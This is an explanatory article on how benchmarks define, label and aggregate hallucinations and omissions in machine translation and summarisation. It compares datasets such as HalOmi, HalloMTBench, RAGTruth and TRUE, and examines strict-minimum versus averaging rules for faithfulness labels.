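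Guerreiro and colleagues don't count a wrong name or date as hallucination, though it can be a critical error, because they see it as a failed attempt to translate something in the source. They also exclude undergeneration, another serious error, in which the translation leaves out part of the source, although some earlier researchers had counted it as hallucination.

To find examples, they trained a small German-to-English model and had it translate about 1.3 million held-out sentences. They expected hallucinations in well under 1% of these, so they used several detectors to pick out suspicious translations and had professional translators assess 3,415 of them. Even in this selection, 2,048 translations were correct and 1,073 had only less severe errors. The remaining 294 (about 9%) were hallucinations: 86 oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached.

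Two translators also labelled the same 400 examples. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment and 0.42 for wrong names and dates. Deciding how much of a sentence must be wrong before a bad translation counts as detached is harder than seeing that a sentence about friendly staff does not translate one about opening windows.

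Some of the published labels can also be disputed. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, reused the hallucinated examples to test detectors for a commercial translation service. In one example, a German fragment that mentions something recorded in Brussels in June is translated as just "Brussels". Vasileva and Sim object that this translation adds nothing. By the study's own definitions, it looks more like undergeneration.

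Guerreiro and colleagues defend the separate category with evidence from detectors. Several detectors usually flagged the same hallucination, whereas most other errors set off only one. COMET-QE, a program that scores translations without a human reference, was good at finding ordinary errors but missed nearly all the fully detached translations. A detector's overall score could hide such a failure, which is a practical reason to label the two groups separately.

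The model generated ten alternatives for each of 200 flagged translations, and a program chose the best. This corrected most of the hallucinations and most of the other errors, so the result does not show that hallucinations have a different cause from other errors.

### Telling a hallucination from a mistranslation

Judging whole sentences does not settle what to do with a single wrong word. Dale and colleagues drew that line in the guidelines for *HalOmi*, which tell annotators to compare an erroneous word in the translation with a word in the source and consider three questions:

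1. Do the two words belong to a common category of meaning?
2. Is there a semantic connection between them?
3. Can the annotator think of a reasonable theory of how one is associated with the other?

The word is hallucinated only if the answer to all three is no.

Output (a) has "2017" where the source has "2019". Both are years, so the answer to the first question is yes and the error is a mistranslation. A summarisation benchmark that compares the two statements would classify this as a contradiction. A patient who reads the wrong date is equally misinformed in both cases, but *HalOmi*'s questions are about how the error relates to the source, not how false the result is.

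The same questions give an odd result for output (c), which translates "about 400 patients a month" as "nearly 5,000 patients a year". Both are numbers of patients, so (c) is not a hallucination, but it isn't a good translation, even if the arithmetic is right. A summariser may work out an annual total, but a translator who does so changes what the clinic said.

The third question is especially lenient, because an imaginative annotator can connect many pairs of words. In the Stockholm example, "train station" is at least related to the underground, while "hotel" seems to have no counterpart. A translation labelled strongly detached in the German study might therefore have only some of its words marked as hallucinated under *HalOmi*'s guidelines.

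An example from *HalOmi* shows how fine these decisions can be. The source says that an ice hockey player had two goals and two assists in Washington's win over Atlanta. The Chinese translation says roughly that he received two awards in a match in Atlanta, but did not receive any award. The annotators marked only the claim that he received no award as hallucinated. They presumably saw "two awards" as a bad translation of the goals and assists, yet they also marked the goals and assists as omitted.

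### Counting words to measure severity

*HalOmi* grades both hallucinations and omissions by length:

- **Word-level:** only one or two words.
- **Partial:** at least three words, but not all of them.
- **Full:** everything, except perhaps one or two words.

These levels are easy to apply, but they don't measure harm. If a translation of the clinic text dropped "a month", it would count as only a word-level omission, yet the clinic would appear to have treated about 400 patients in total. Leaving out a long but empty phrase would count as a partial omission, even though it barely changed the meaning. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their levels ignore how badly an error distorts the meaning, and note that other researchers have also struggled to define severity.

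Professional translators labelled the data after passing a required 15-item test, which included five mistranslations they had to tell apart from hallucinations. One translator annotated each language and a second reviewed the work. The review probably caught many slips, but the reviewer had already seen the labels and so was not an independent annotator, which means there is no kappa to compare with those from the German study. After filtering, each direction had between 144 and 197 translations.

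The filtering removed any translation that was garbled or in another language. Dale and colleagues excluded such text because it is obviously bad, and so unlikely to mislead anyone, and because a program can recognise it without the source. A hallucination or omission is visible only when someone compares the translation with the source.

### Missing content

Output (e) shows why an entailment test is not enough for translation. With S for the source and T for the output, the two requirements are:

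$$S \models T \quad \text{(the output adds nothing unsupported)}$$

$$T \models S \quad \text{(the output leaves nothing out)}$$

A summary only has to be entailed by its source, but a translation also has to entail its source, at least approximately. The clinic text entails (e), but not the reverse, because (e) gives no patient numbers. A detector that checks only whether the source supports the output will pass (e), because that check does not catch omissions.

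*HalOmi* labels omissions separately and would count (e) as a partial omission. Hallucinations and omissions often occur together, since a translation entirely unrelated to its source also leaves out all of the source's content. *HalOmi* counts a translation with both problems as a hallucination, and tests omission detectors only on translations without hallucinations.

Omissions were much more common than hallucinations in the data. At least 17% of the translations in every direction had an omission, while the share with a hallucination was as low as 3%. These figures overstate how often the errors occur in ordinary use, because Dale and colleagues favoured suspicious translations when choosing their sample, but they suggest that a score for hallucinations alone would miss many incomplete translations.

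Detectors also need to look for different signs of hallucinations and omissions. One simple detector uses the probability that the translation model gave to its own words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 for ranking hallucinations by severity but only 0.56 for omissions. A model can assign high probability to a translation that leaves something out, because every word it did write may be right. Another detector, which measures how much each source word contributed to the output, scored 0.58 for hallucinations and 0.77 for omissions.

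People don't always agree on what is missing. *HalOmi* marks an omission where the English is that manufacturers make most televisions "in a way to please the general public" and the Spanish drops "in a way", though this loses hardly any meaning. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement between rounds of human annotation was only 0.36 for omissions, 0.26 for additions and 0.17 for "non-translation", which in MQM usually means output too poor to divide into separate errors. All four language models tested as annotators agreed with people even less on these labels, perhaps because such errors are rare.

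Omission remains a problem in some difficult translation tasks. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four leading language models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali. A program measured how far each translation was from three published human translations, and a panel of language models judged the 1,203 most distant ones. Omissions and truncations were the most common type of major error, ahead of additions and hallucinations. But distance alone was a poor sign of error, since the panel accepted about 80% of the translations just above the cut-off as valid alternatives.

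### Wrong languages and untranslated text

Large language models can fail in ways that older translation systems seldom did. In the multilingual study, Guerreiro and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes wrote in the wrong language, added text or declined to translate. One output was an explanation that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated into Vietnamese.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, widened the definition to include some of these failures. For their benchmark, HalloMTBench, a hallucination is any output that departs from the limits set by the source or by the instruction to translate. They use four types in two groups:

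| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction detachment | Untranslated content | An English message comes back as an English paraphrase instead of Chinese |
| Instruction detachment | Incorrect language | A request for Japanese produces Chinese |
| Source detachment | Extraneous addition | Someone "got" a television box, and the Chinese says they bought it on the shopping site Tmall |
| Source detachment | Repetition | A hotel description ends in one Chinese character, repeated over and over |

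*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) goes further still and counts any failure to follow the translation instruction, including a refusal, as a hallucination. An English apology in place of a Chinese translation does not fit neatly into any of HalloMTBench's four types.

The case for this broader definition is practical. A language model translates in response to a prompt, and a Spanish translation doesn't help a user who needs Portuguese. But a good Spanish translation may be entirely faithful to the English source, and a verbatim copy of the source certainly is. Counting these outputs as hallucinations changes the word's meaning from "unsupported by the source" to "not what the user asked for". It also reverses the decision in *HalOmi* to discard text in another language. Dale and colleagues are probably right that a Portuguese reader would notice Spanish at once, but a company that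 sends out automatic translations in a language none of its staff can read might not.

The definition of hallucination has a large effect on the results. About 69% of the hallucinations that GPT-4o-mini contributed to HalloMTBench were in the wrong language, so a definition that excluded wrong-language output would remove most of them. For Qwen3-Max, about 69% were extraneous additions, which would mostly remain.

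Even the wrong-language label is not always clear. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a heading about small arms, followed by two dates, that a model was supposed to translate into Japanese. They classify the output as Chinese, but a Japanese reader could accept nearly all of it, because Japanese writes "small arms" with the same four characters and uses the same characters in dates. The judge is a language model prompted to name the language of the output, which is difficult when a short text could belong to either.

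### Why HalloMTBench's rates are so high

Wu and colleagues tested 17 models on HalloMTBench and found hallucination rates from 33.19%, for GPT-4o-mini, to 83.99%, for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small model built for translation. Because of how the researchers chose the test sentences, these rates don't show how often the models hallucinate in everyday use.

The benchmark was built from about 4 million English sentences. Four models translated each one into one of 11 languages, which gave about 16 million translations. Three language models judged the translations, and linguists then checked and classified those that at least two of the models had flagged. The final benchmark has 5,435 items, about one for every 3,000 translations, and each is a sentence on which at least one model had already failed.

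The 17 models then translated these sentences again. In the unselected data, the hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. A 33% rate on the benchmark therefore applies to sentences that had already caused translation problems.

Selection also affects comparisons between models. The four models that supplied the failures were also tested, and a model is likely to fail again on a sentence it has already got wrong. GPT-4o-mini was one of the four but still had the lowest rate. The overall rate also depends much more on how well a model translates into Portuguese than into Chinese, because 1,025 items are translations into Portuguese and only 51 are into Chinese.

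The same effect may help explain why leading models scored close to 0% on older benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain sentences that earlier systems failed on, and there is no particular reason to expect a newer model to fail on the same ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the older benchmarks are obsolete. That seems right for ranking current models, although researchers can still use them to test whether a detector recognises a detached translation.

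HalloMTBench also leaves out some serious errors. It counts a translation as faithful if none of the four types applies, so output (e) would pass with half its content missing. It has no separate type for wholly unrelated text. The judging prompt for additions refers to "specific factual information", so the judge might miss a fluent but irrelevant opinion.

Wu and colleagues report that their judges agreed with the linguists on 93.68% of the extraneous additions and on nearly all items of the other types. Because the benchmark contains only translations that those judges had flagged, the figures show that the judges were consistent on known hallucinations but don't show how many they missed among the 16 million translations.

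### Small additions, helpful and otherwise

The hardest additions to classify are often only a word or two long. Vasileva and Sim prefer "overgeneration" for extra content in general, because some of it is useful. They keep the older categories of oscillatory and detached output, and put refusals in the detached group. They add a "minimally detached" category for fluent, largely correct translations with a couple of plausible words that are not in the source. Partially detached output contains a larger chunk of extra text, such as a cheerful introduction to the translation.

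In Vasileva and Sim's main example, an English sentence describes the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" as a threat to peace. The sentence names no country, but the Dutch translation adds North Korea. The writer may well have meant North Korea, and an earlier sentence might have said so, but Vasileva and Sim warn that the addition could be politically sensitive. Other additions make advertising more enthusiastic. In Italian, a sea view becomes "breathtaking" and a large screen becomes "large and bright".

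Human translators also add words, for good reasons. They may spell out something that the original audience would know but the new audience would not, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found language models doing the same in translations into Italian:

- "NSW" became "New South Wales".
- "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, became the usual Italian expression.
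- "Biden's DOJ" became Biden's Department of Justice.
- "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

The first three are hard to fault, since they only replace abbreviations that Italian readers might not recognise. The fourth is more doubtful. Vasileva and Sim consider "shop" correct, but the quoted sentence would fit a bar or a garage equally well. If nothing else in the text identifies Al's business, the model guessed, as GPT-4 did when it said Johnny was Greg and Betsy's son.

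*HalOmi* makes no exception for explicitation. One of its English sentences calls Newt Gingrich a former "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish translation renders "House" as "Cámara de Representantes" (House of Representatives). The annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated, although this is the normal Spanish name and the addition is true. They also marked "amigo" as hallucinated in a model's translation of "Bye". The severity levels don't distinguish the helpful addition from the one that implies a friendship not mentioned in the source, because both are only one or two words long.

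Automatic detection is difficult for the same reason. One of Vasileva and Sim's detectors matches each word in the translation to words in the source and flags any run of two or more unmatched words. They tested it on 197 English-to-Italian translations, of which 22 contained labelled overgenerations. It found 17 of these, a recall of 0.77. The five it missed were all one-word additions. It also flagged 59 translations without a labelled overgeneration, so its precision was only 0.22.

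Explicitation accounted for only three of the 59 false alarms. Many of the others arose because the two languages express things differently. For example, children who "get" 56 toy pieces in the English text "have at their disposal" 56 in the Italian. However, these translations came from 2023 models, and the clearest cases of explicitation came from newer models in 2025. If models keep getting better at explaining things for a new audience, a detector that treats every unmatched phrase as an error will penalise more good translations.

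### The clinic outputs as translations

The table applies the three main schemes to the clinic outputs. Outputs (d) and (e) are each the model's entire translation. In the other rows, the rest of the translation is correct, and (b) and (f) are extra sentences.

| Output | Guerreiro and colleagues | Dale and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) wrong year | mistranslated date | mistranslation | no hallucination, unless a judge treats 2017 as added information |
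| (b) north of England | no clear category | partial hallucination, unless the annotator connects it with "Leeds" | extraneous addition |
| (c) nearly 5,000 a year | other error | mistranslation | no hallucination, unless a judge treats the total as added information |
| (d) "I love hearing about new clinics!" | strongly detached | full hallucination and full omission | extraneous addition, though it states no specific fact |
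| (e) opening date only | undergeneration | partial omission | no hallucination |
| (f) run by a charity | no clear category | partial hallucination | extraneous addition |

(b) and (f) don't clearly fit the German study's categories, which describe whole translations, because one extra sentence doesn't make the other two sentences unrelated to the source. For (b), the purpose of the addition also matters. A translator might reasonably tell Japanese readers where Leeds is, but probably in a short phrase rather than a new sentence.

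### Results for current models

Recent tests of translation models often report several types of error instead of a single hallucination rate. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team compares two generations of its own translation model on 5,000 real-world samples, using two language models as judges. The table shows the percentage of translations with at least one error of each type.

| Error type | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
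|---|---|---|
| Omission or addition | 21.2 | 5.5 |
| Mistranslation | 56.0 | 31.8 |
| Terminology | 28.3 | 17.9 |
| Failure to follow instructions | 16.5 | 9.8 |

Nearly a third of the newer model's translations contain a mistranslation. If a benchmark counted every misrepresentation of the source as a hallucination, as many summarisation benchmarks do, the model would appear to hallucinate at least that often. Most of these errors would probably not count as hallucinations under *HalOmi*'s questions. Many must also be fairly small, since only 2.2% of the translations scored below 60 out of 100.

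A rate for unsupported additions cannot be calculated from these figures, because the first row combines additions with omissions and some additions also seem to appear in other rows. For example, the older model inserted the Chinese for "outstanding efficacy" into an advertisement for a food supplement, which the team presents as a mistranslation. Vasileva and Sim would probably call it a minimally detached overgeneration. When the older model continued a text beyond its end, the team counted that as a failure to follow instructions, but it would count as an extraneous addition under HalloMTBench.

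In at least one commercial setting, video game translation, the stronger models now rarely produce output in the wrong language. Human evaluators found it in 0.24% of samples from Hy-MT3, 0.38% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.58% from GPT-5.5, compared with 2.11% from Gemma4-26B and 2.81% from Qwen3.6-35B. Even rare failures matter here because text in the wrong language can break the game software.

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examines translations by language models into English from several languages with little training data. Hallucinations were common in every model's translations from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken mainly around Lake Chad. Some translations were random, others were on the right topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and others translated the sentence and then added to it. Hallucinations were especially common in medical conversations,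 and in many cases the whole set of translated conversations was hallucinated.

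## The unit that is labelled and the rule that combines the labels

A one-sentence summary of the clinic text might read, "The Leeds clinic, which a charity runs, opened in 2019 and treats about 400 patients a month." The source supports everything except the claim that a charity runs the clinic. Annotators could agree on that completely and still report different scores, because benchmarks label units of different sizes.

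| Unit | What counts as unfaithful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Words or spans | "which a charity runs" | 4 of 17 words |
| Claims | a charity runs the clinic | 1 of 3 claims |
| Sentences | the sentence | 1 of 1 |
| Whole outputs | the summary | 1 of 1 |

The sentence score depends partly on style. If the model had put the charity in a second sentence, one of the two sentences would be unfaithful, though the content would be the same. Scoring by claim avoids this problem, but someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. A list that also includes "the clinic is in Leeds" has four claims, so the unfaithful share falls to a quarter. Lewis and colleagues' annotators did not always list the same claims for the same conversation.

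### Spans and whole responses in RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark with labels on individual words. It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model works from documents or data supplied with the prompt. Six models wrote 17,790 responses, which answer questions from web passages, describe businesses from structured data and reviews, or summarise news. Annotators marked each unfaithful span as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. Additions that might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, still count as hallucinations, but they carry an extra flag so that users of the data can exclude them.

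Two annotators labelled each response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, and neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. Agreement on spans can be lower because two people may notice the same error but mark different words.

This also affects detectors' scores, because RAGTruth bases them on how many characters the detectors' spans share with the human ones. In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy but gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The model's answer merges the two statements, and the annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". A detector that marked only "20 and 32 weeks" would have found the error but covered only 15 of the 58 annotated characters, giving it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.26 and an F1 of 0.41.

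Detectors therefore score much lower on spans than on whole responses:

| Detector | F1, responses (%) | F1, spans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo with a prompt | 52.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo with a prompt | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 78.7 | 52.7 |

Some of the gap comes from real failures to locate errors, since only 18.4% of the characters that GPT-4-turbo flagged were in human-marked spans. The trained model may also have learned where these annotators tend to start and end a span. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026), for example, still uses the character-based measure.

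The unit can even change which model looks better. These are the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the 2023 versions) on the 1,033 business descriptions each wrote:

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a hallucination | 272 | 290 |
| Hallucinated spans | 384 | 354 |
| Spans per 100 words | 0.18 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 had fewer hallucinated spans but more faulty responses. It also had more spans per 100 words, which implies that its descriptions were much shorter. The gap between 272 and 290 could easily be chance, but two of Meta's models show a larger reversal. Across all three tasks, Llama-2-13B had fewer faulty responses than Llama-2-7B (1,677 against 1,832) but more hallucinated spans (3,799 against 3,302), so its faulty responses contained more spans on average.

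### One unsupported unit is enough

Most benchmarks eventually need one label for the whole output, and they usually get it from a strict rule: an output is faithful only if every unit in it is faithful. If $s_i$ is 1 for a faithful unit and 0 for an unfaithful one, the label for an output with $M$ units is the minimum:

$$y = \min(s_1, \dots, s_M)$$

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this rule to RAGTruth's question-answering responses, counting a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span of any type. The hallucination rates range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. The paper acknowledges that the rule loses detail, since a subtle embellishment counts as much as a flat contradiction.

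The rule also penalises length. If each sentence has a probability $e$ of being unfaithful, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{output unfaithful}) = 1 - (1 - e)^M$$

With 3% of sentences unfaithful, the rates are as follows.

| Sentences in the summary | Summaries that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 15 | 37% |

If one unfaithful sentence makes a whole summary count as unfaithful, a model can be more accurate per sentence and still score worse. A model that writes three-sentence summaries with 3% of sentences unfaithful fails on about 9% of its summaries, while one that writes eight-sentence summaries with 2% of sentences unfaithful fails on about 15%. To keep failures below 5% at eight sentences, a model would need an error rate of about 0.6% per sentence.

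Real errors probably cluster, because a confusing article can cause several at once. In the extreme case, where every summary is either wrong throughout or right throughout, 3% of summaries would fail at any length. The true effect of length should lie between no effect and the effect shown in the table.

The strict rule makes sense for a company that wants to block any summary containing an error. It is less useful for comparing models that write at different lengths, unless the benchmark also reports the error rate per sentence.

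### How TRUE made binary labels

Many datasets did not originally have a faithful-or-unfaithful label. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) converted 11 of them to a common binary format to compare detectors. They chose one label per text partly because it matches the practical task of filtering out unfaithful outputs. The table shows their conversion rules for the summarisation and dialogue datasets that human annotators had labelled in more detail.

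| Dataset | Rule for "consistent" | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | all three experts give 5 out of 5 | 81.6% |
| QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail | majority vote on each sentence, then every sentence must pass | 48.1% |
| QAGS, BBC | the same | 48.5% |
| FRANK | the same | 33.2% |
| Maynez and colleagues, BBC | majority finds no hallucination in the summary | 10.2% |
| BEGIN | the snippet entails the sentence | 33.7% |
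| DialFact | the evidence supports the reply, personal replies excluded | 38.5% |

SummEval is a collection of news summaries that people scored from 1 to 5 for consistency and three other qualities. Suppose three experts give a summary 5, 5 and 4 for consistency. The TRUE benchmark labels it inconsistent because one score is below 5. A majority rule would label it consistent because two of the three scores are 5. Readers can't tell from the binary label whether the expert who chose 4 saw a real error or just rarely gives top marks.

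Requiring annotators to be unanimous has the same effect as applying the strict rule to sentences. If each expert independently marks down 5% of flawless summaries, the unanimity rule rejects about 14% of them, while a majority rule rejects fewer than 1%. TRUE also ignores the scores that five crowd workers gave each summary, a common practice according to *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024).

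*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) states the same rule for SummEval as TRUE, a 5 from every annotator, but reports that 90.6% of summaries are consistent, compared with 81.6% in TRUE. SummaC lists 1,700 summaries and TRUE lists 1,600, but even if the extra 100 were all consistent, TRUE's share would rise only to about 83%. *Near-Negative Distinction* (2022) describes SummaC's procedure as requiring a 5 from a majority of annotators, which may explain the difference. A summary scored 5, 5, 4 would then count as consistent, raising the share, but neither paper confirms that this caused the difference.

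In the QAGS paper, *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) showed crowd workers an article and one summary sentence at a time. They took a majority vote on each sentence and averaged the results, so a summary with two of its three sentences judged consistent scored 0.67. TRUE uses the same votes but gives that summary a 0. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) later relabelled some of these summaries in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. They started from TRUE's version, in which 51.9% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries are labelled as hallucinated.

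It also matters whether a benchmark combines the annotators or the sentences first. Suppose three annotators read a three-sentence summary, and each finds an error in a different sentence:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | unfaithful | faithful | faithful | unfaithful |
| Annotator B | faithful | unfaithful | faithful | unfaithful |
| Annotator C | faithful | faithful | unfaithful | unfaithful |
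| Majority | faithful | faithful | faithful | unfaithful |

Under TRUE's rule for FRANK, every sentence passes by two votes to one, so the summary counts as consistent. SummaC describes a different rule for the same dataset, in which a majority of annotators must find no error in the summary. Under that rule the summary fails, because all three annotators found an error. Both collections report that 33.2% of FRANK summaries are consistent, so summaries on which the two rules disagree may be rare, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

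Labels in a common format can still differ in what they count as consistent. Of the two BBC datasets in TRUE, Maynez and colleagues' has 10.2% consistent summaries and QAGS has 48.5%. The summaries came from different systems, and Wang and colleagues also restored each article's opening sentence before annotation in QAGS. A fact that appeared only in that sentence therefore counted as an addition in Maynez and colleagues' dataset but was supported by the source in QAGS.

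The rules for dialogue also conflict. TRUE does not require opinions and small talk to be supported, so it leaves personal replies out of DialFact. But for BEGIN, it counts every sentence that the snippet does not entail as inconsistent, including generic ones such as greetings.

### Detectors that average

Some detectors combine sentence scores differently from the benchmarks that test them. The simpler of the two detectors in SummaC uses a language inference model to compare every summary sentence with every source sentence. It keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. In one example, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which gives an average of 0.67, whereas taking the minimum would give 0.04.

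A single error lowers the average less in a longer summary. If seven of eight sentences score 1 and the other scores 0, the average is 0.875. A cut-off of 0.8 would catch the error in the three-sentence summary but miss the one in the eight-sentence summary, although both summaries fail under the strict rule.

Checking the whole summary at once can be worse still. The same inference model gave the three-sentence example a 0.91 probability of entailment when it compared the full texts. Across the six datasets in SummaC, splitting both texts into sentences raised one model's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. But with a model trained on more suitable data, accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting. Splitting can also separate evidence that is needed together, since a summary sentence that combines two source sentences may not follow from either one alone.

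### Do human annotators average as well?

Human annotators who give a single verdict on a whole summary are supposed to reject it for one unsupported sentence, but they too might accept it if most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias* on four benchmarks with one label per summary.

They split each summary into sentences and had five language models judge each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They combined each judge's labels by taking the minimum, as the strict rule requires, and separately by taking the mean. They then measured how strongly each result correlated with the benchmark's own label. If annotators follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate, the minimum should correlate more strongly than the mean.

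The table gives the correlations as minimum / mean. Below each benchmark's name are its number of summaries and their average length in sentences.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN (1,017; 3.3) | AggreFact-Other (644; 2.1) | DiverSumm (563; 8.5) | HaluEval (20,000; 3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
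| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, where most of the gaps are small. When Zhang and colleagues used the judges' probabilities instead of their yes-or-no labels, the minimum did better for three of the five judges on DiverSumm.

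They point out that small gaps do not prove that annotators were strict. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from an annotator who accepted any summary with at least half its sentences faithful. That is a fair point, but it also means that these correlations are weak evidence either way about how strict the annotators were for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm.

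### Noisy judges and the minimum

One objection is that judging errors distort the minimum more than the mean. Suppose a judge mislabels 15% of sentences. It will wrongly flag at least one sentence in about 39% of fully faithful three-sentence summaries. Each time, the minimum drops from 1 to 0, while the mean usually drops only to 0.67. The mean could therefore correlate better than the minimum even if the annotators had always followed the strict rule.

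Zhang and colleagues reply with a mathematical threshold for the judges' error rate. In their model, each of a summary's $M$ sentences is faithful with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a strict annotator accepts the summary only if all of them are faithful. With a perfect judge, the minimum matches the annotator's label exactly, so its correlation is 1. The correlation $\rho$ for the mean is lower:

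$$\rho^2 = \frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + \dots + p^{M-1}}$$

Suppose a strict annotator passes a summary only if every sentence is faithful. If each of three sentences is independently faithful with probability $p = 0.9$ and the judge makes no errors, the annotator's labels have a correlation of 1 with the minimum of the sentence labels and about 0.95 with their mean. As the judge's error rate rises, the minimum's correlation falls faster, until the two are equal. Below that error rate, a strict annotator's labels should correlate better with the minimum, so a higher correlation with the mean shows that the labels are not strict.

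The model predicts that the minimum will perform better when the judge's error rate is below an estimated threshold of 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, it predicts the same at any error rate below 50%. To estimate the judges' actual error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark. The estimates ranged from 10% to 29%, and each was below the threshold for its benchmark.

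These estimates are less secure than the paper suggests, because some of its published 95% confidence intervals extend above the thresholds, contrary to its text. On AggreFact-CNN, the upper bounds for the five judges range from 22% to 26%, all above the 17.5% threshold. On AggreFact-Other, the annotator found 54% of the sentences too unclear or fragmentary to label, which left only 28, and the intervals for three judges cross the threshold.

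The assumption of independent sentences is a bigger problem. Suppose half of a set of two-sentence summaries are entirely faithful, the other half are entirely unfaithful, and annotators apply the strict rule perfectly. If a judge gets 20% of sentences wrong, the minimum of its sentence scores correlates with the human labels at 0.63 and the mean at 0.73. The mean correlates better, even though the annotators didn't average, because both sentences have the same true label and the average of two noisy judgments is more reliable than the lower one. Real summaries are less uniform, but in the hand-labelled samples, 60% of HaluEval summaries and 28% of DiverSumm summaries were entirely faithful or entirely unfaithful.

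The model also assumes that judges are as likely to pass an unfaithful sentence as to flag a faithful one. But they were prompted to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, which would tend to add false alarms, and these are particularly damaging to the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the maximum sentence score, which accepts a summary if even one sentence is faithful, and the result adds to the doubt about AggreFact-Other. For two of the five judges, the maximum correlated with the labels better than the mean did, although no sensible annotator would use that rule. False alarms on broken sentence fragments could produce this pattern, but it is not obvious that averaging by annotators would.

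### Labels that nobody gave to a whole summary

The test concerns people who judge a summary as a whole, but many of the labels did not come from such judgements. In HaluEval (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated summaries on request, and the faithful ones are the original reference summaries. No annotator judged either kind, so we cannot use these labels to learn how people average when they judge a whole summary.

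HaluEval has no human verdicts, yet the mean still beat the minimum for all five judges, so something other than human averaging must be able to produce this result. One possible cause is noisy judges. Another is that some of the reference summaries contain unsupported text, such as links to other articles, but are labelled faithful anyway.

The other benchmarks mix labels given to whole summaries with labels built from smaller units. Of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, 399 come from SummEval, whose annotators scored whole summaries. Another 300 come from Cao and Wang's CLIFF, whose annotators marked individual spans. The benchmark's designers then applied the strict rule to those spans, so an annotator could miss an error but could not excuse one because the rest of the summary was good. Just over half of the summaries in DiverSumm are of scientific papers and government reports, and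 annotators originally judged these summaries sentence by sentence. A fairer test would use only the labels that people gave to whole summaries.

### Errors that the labels missed

A manual audit gives more direct evidence that some labels are too generous. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that were labelled faithful in a benchmark even though all five judges flagged at least one sentence. An annotator who couldn't see the labels then checked the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

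| Benchmark | Faithful-labelled summaries that all judges flagged | Summaries checked | Sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 |

Some of these are clear mistakes. For example, one SummEval summary says Barcelona is six points ahead, when the article says the team is six games from winning the title. Others are harder to call factual errors. Three of the four DiverSumm examples in the paper are standard phrases or links, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant." VeriGray might label that sentence No-Fact instead of unfaithful.

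The counts are small, and the audit covers only summaries labelled faithful, so it could not reveal labels that were too strict. A missed error also doesn't prove that the annotator was averaging. An annotator who noticed the Barcelona mistake but judged the summary good enough was averaging, while one who never noticed it may have been applying the strict rule carelessly. Both would give the same label, but clearer instructions would help mainly with the first problem, and shorter units or more annotators with the second.

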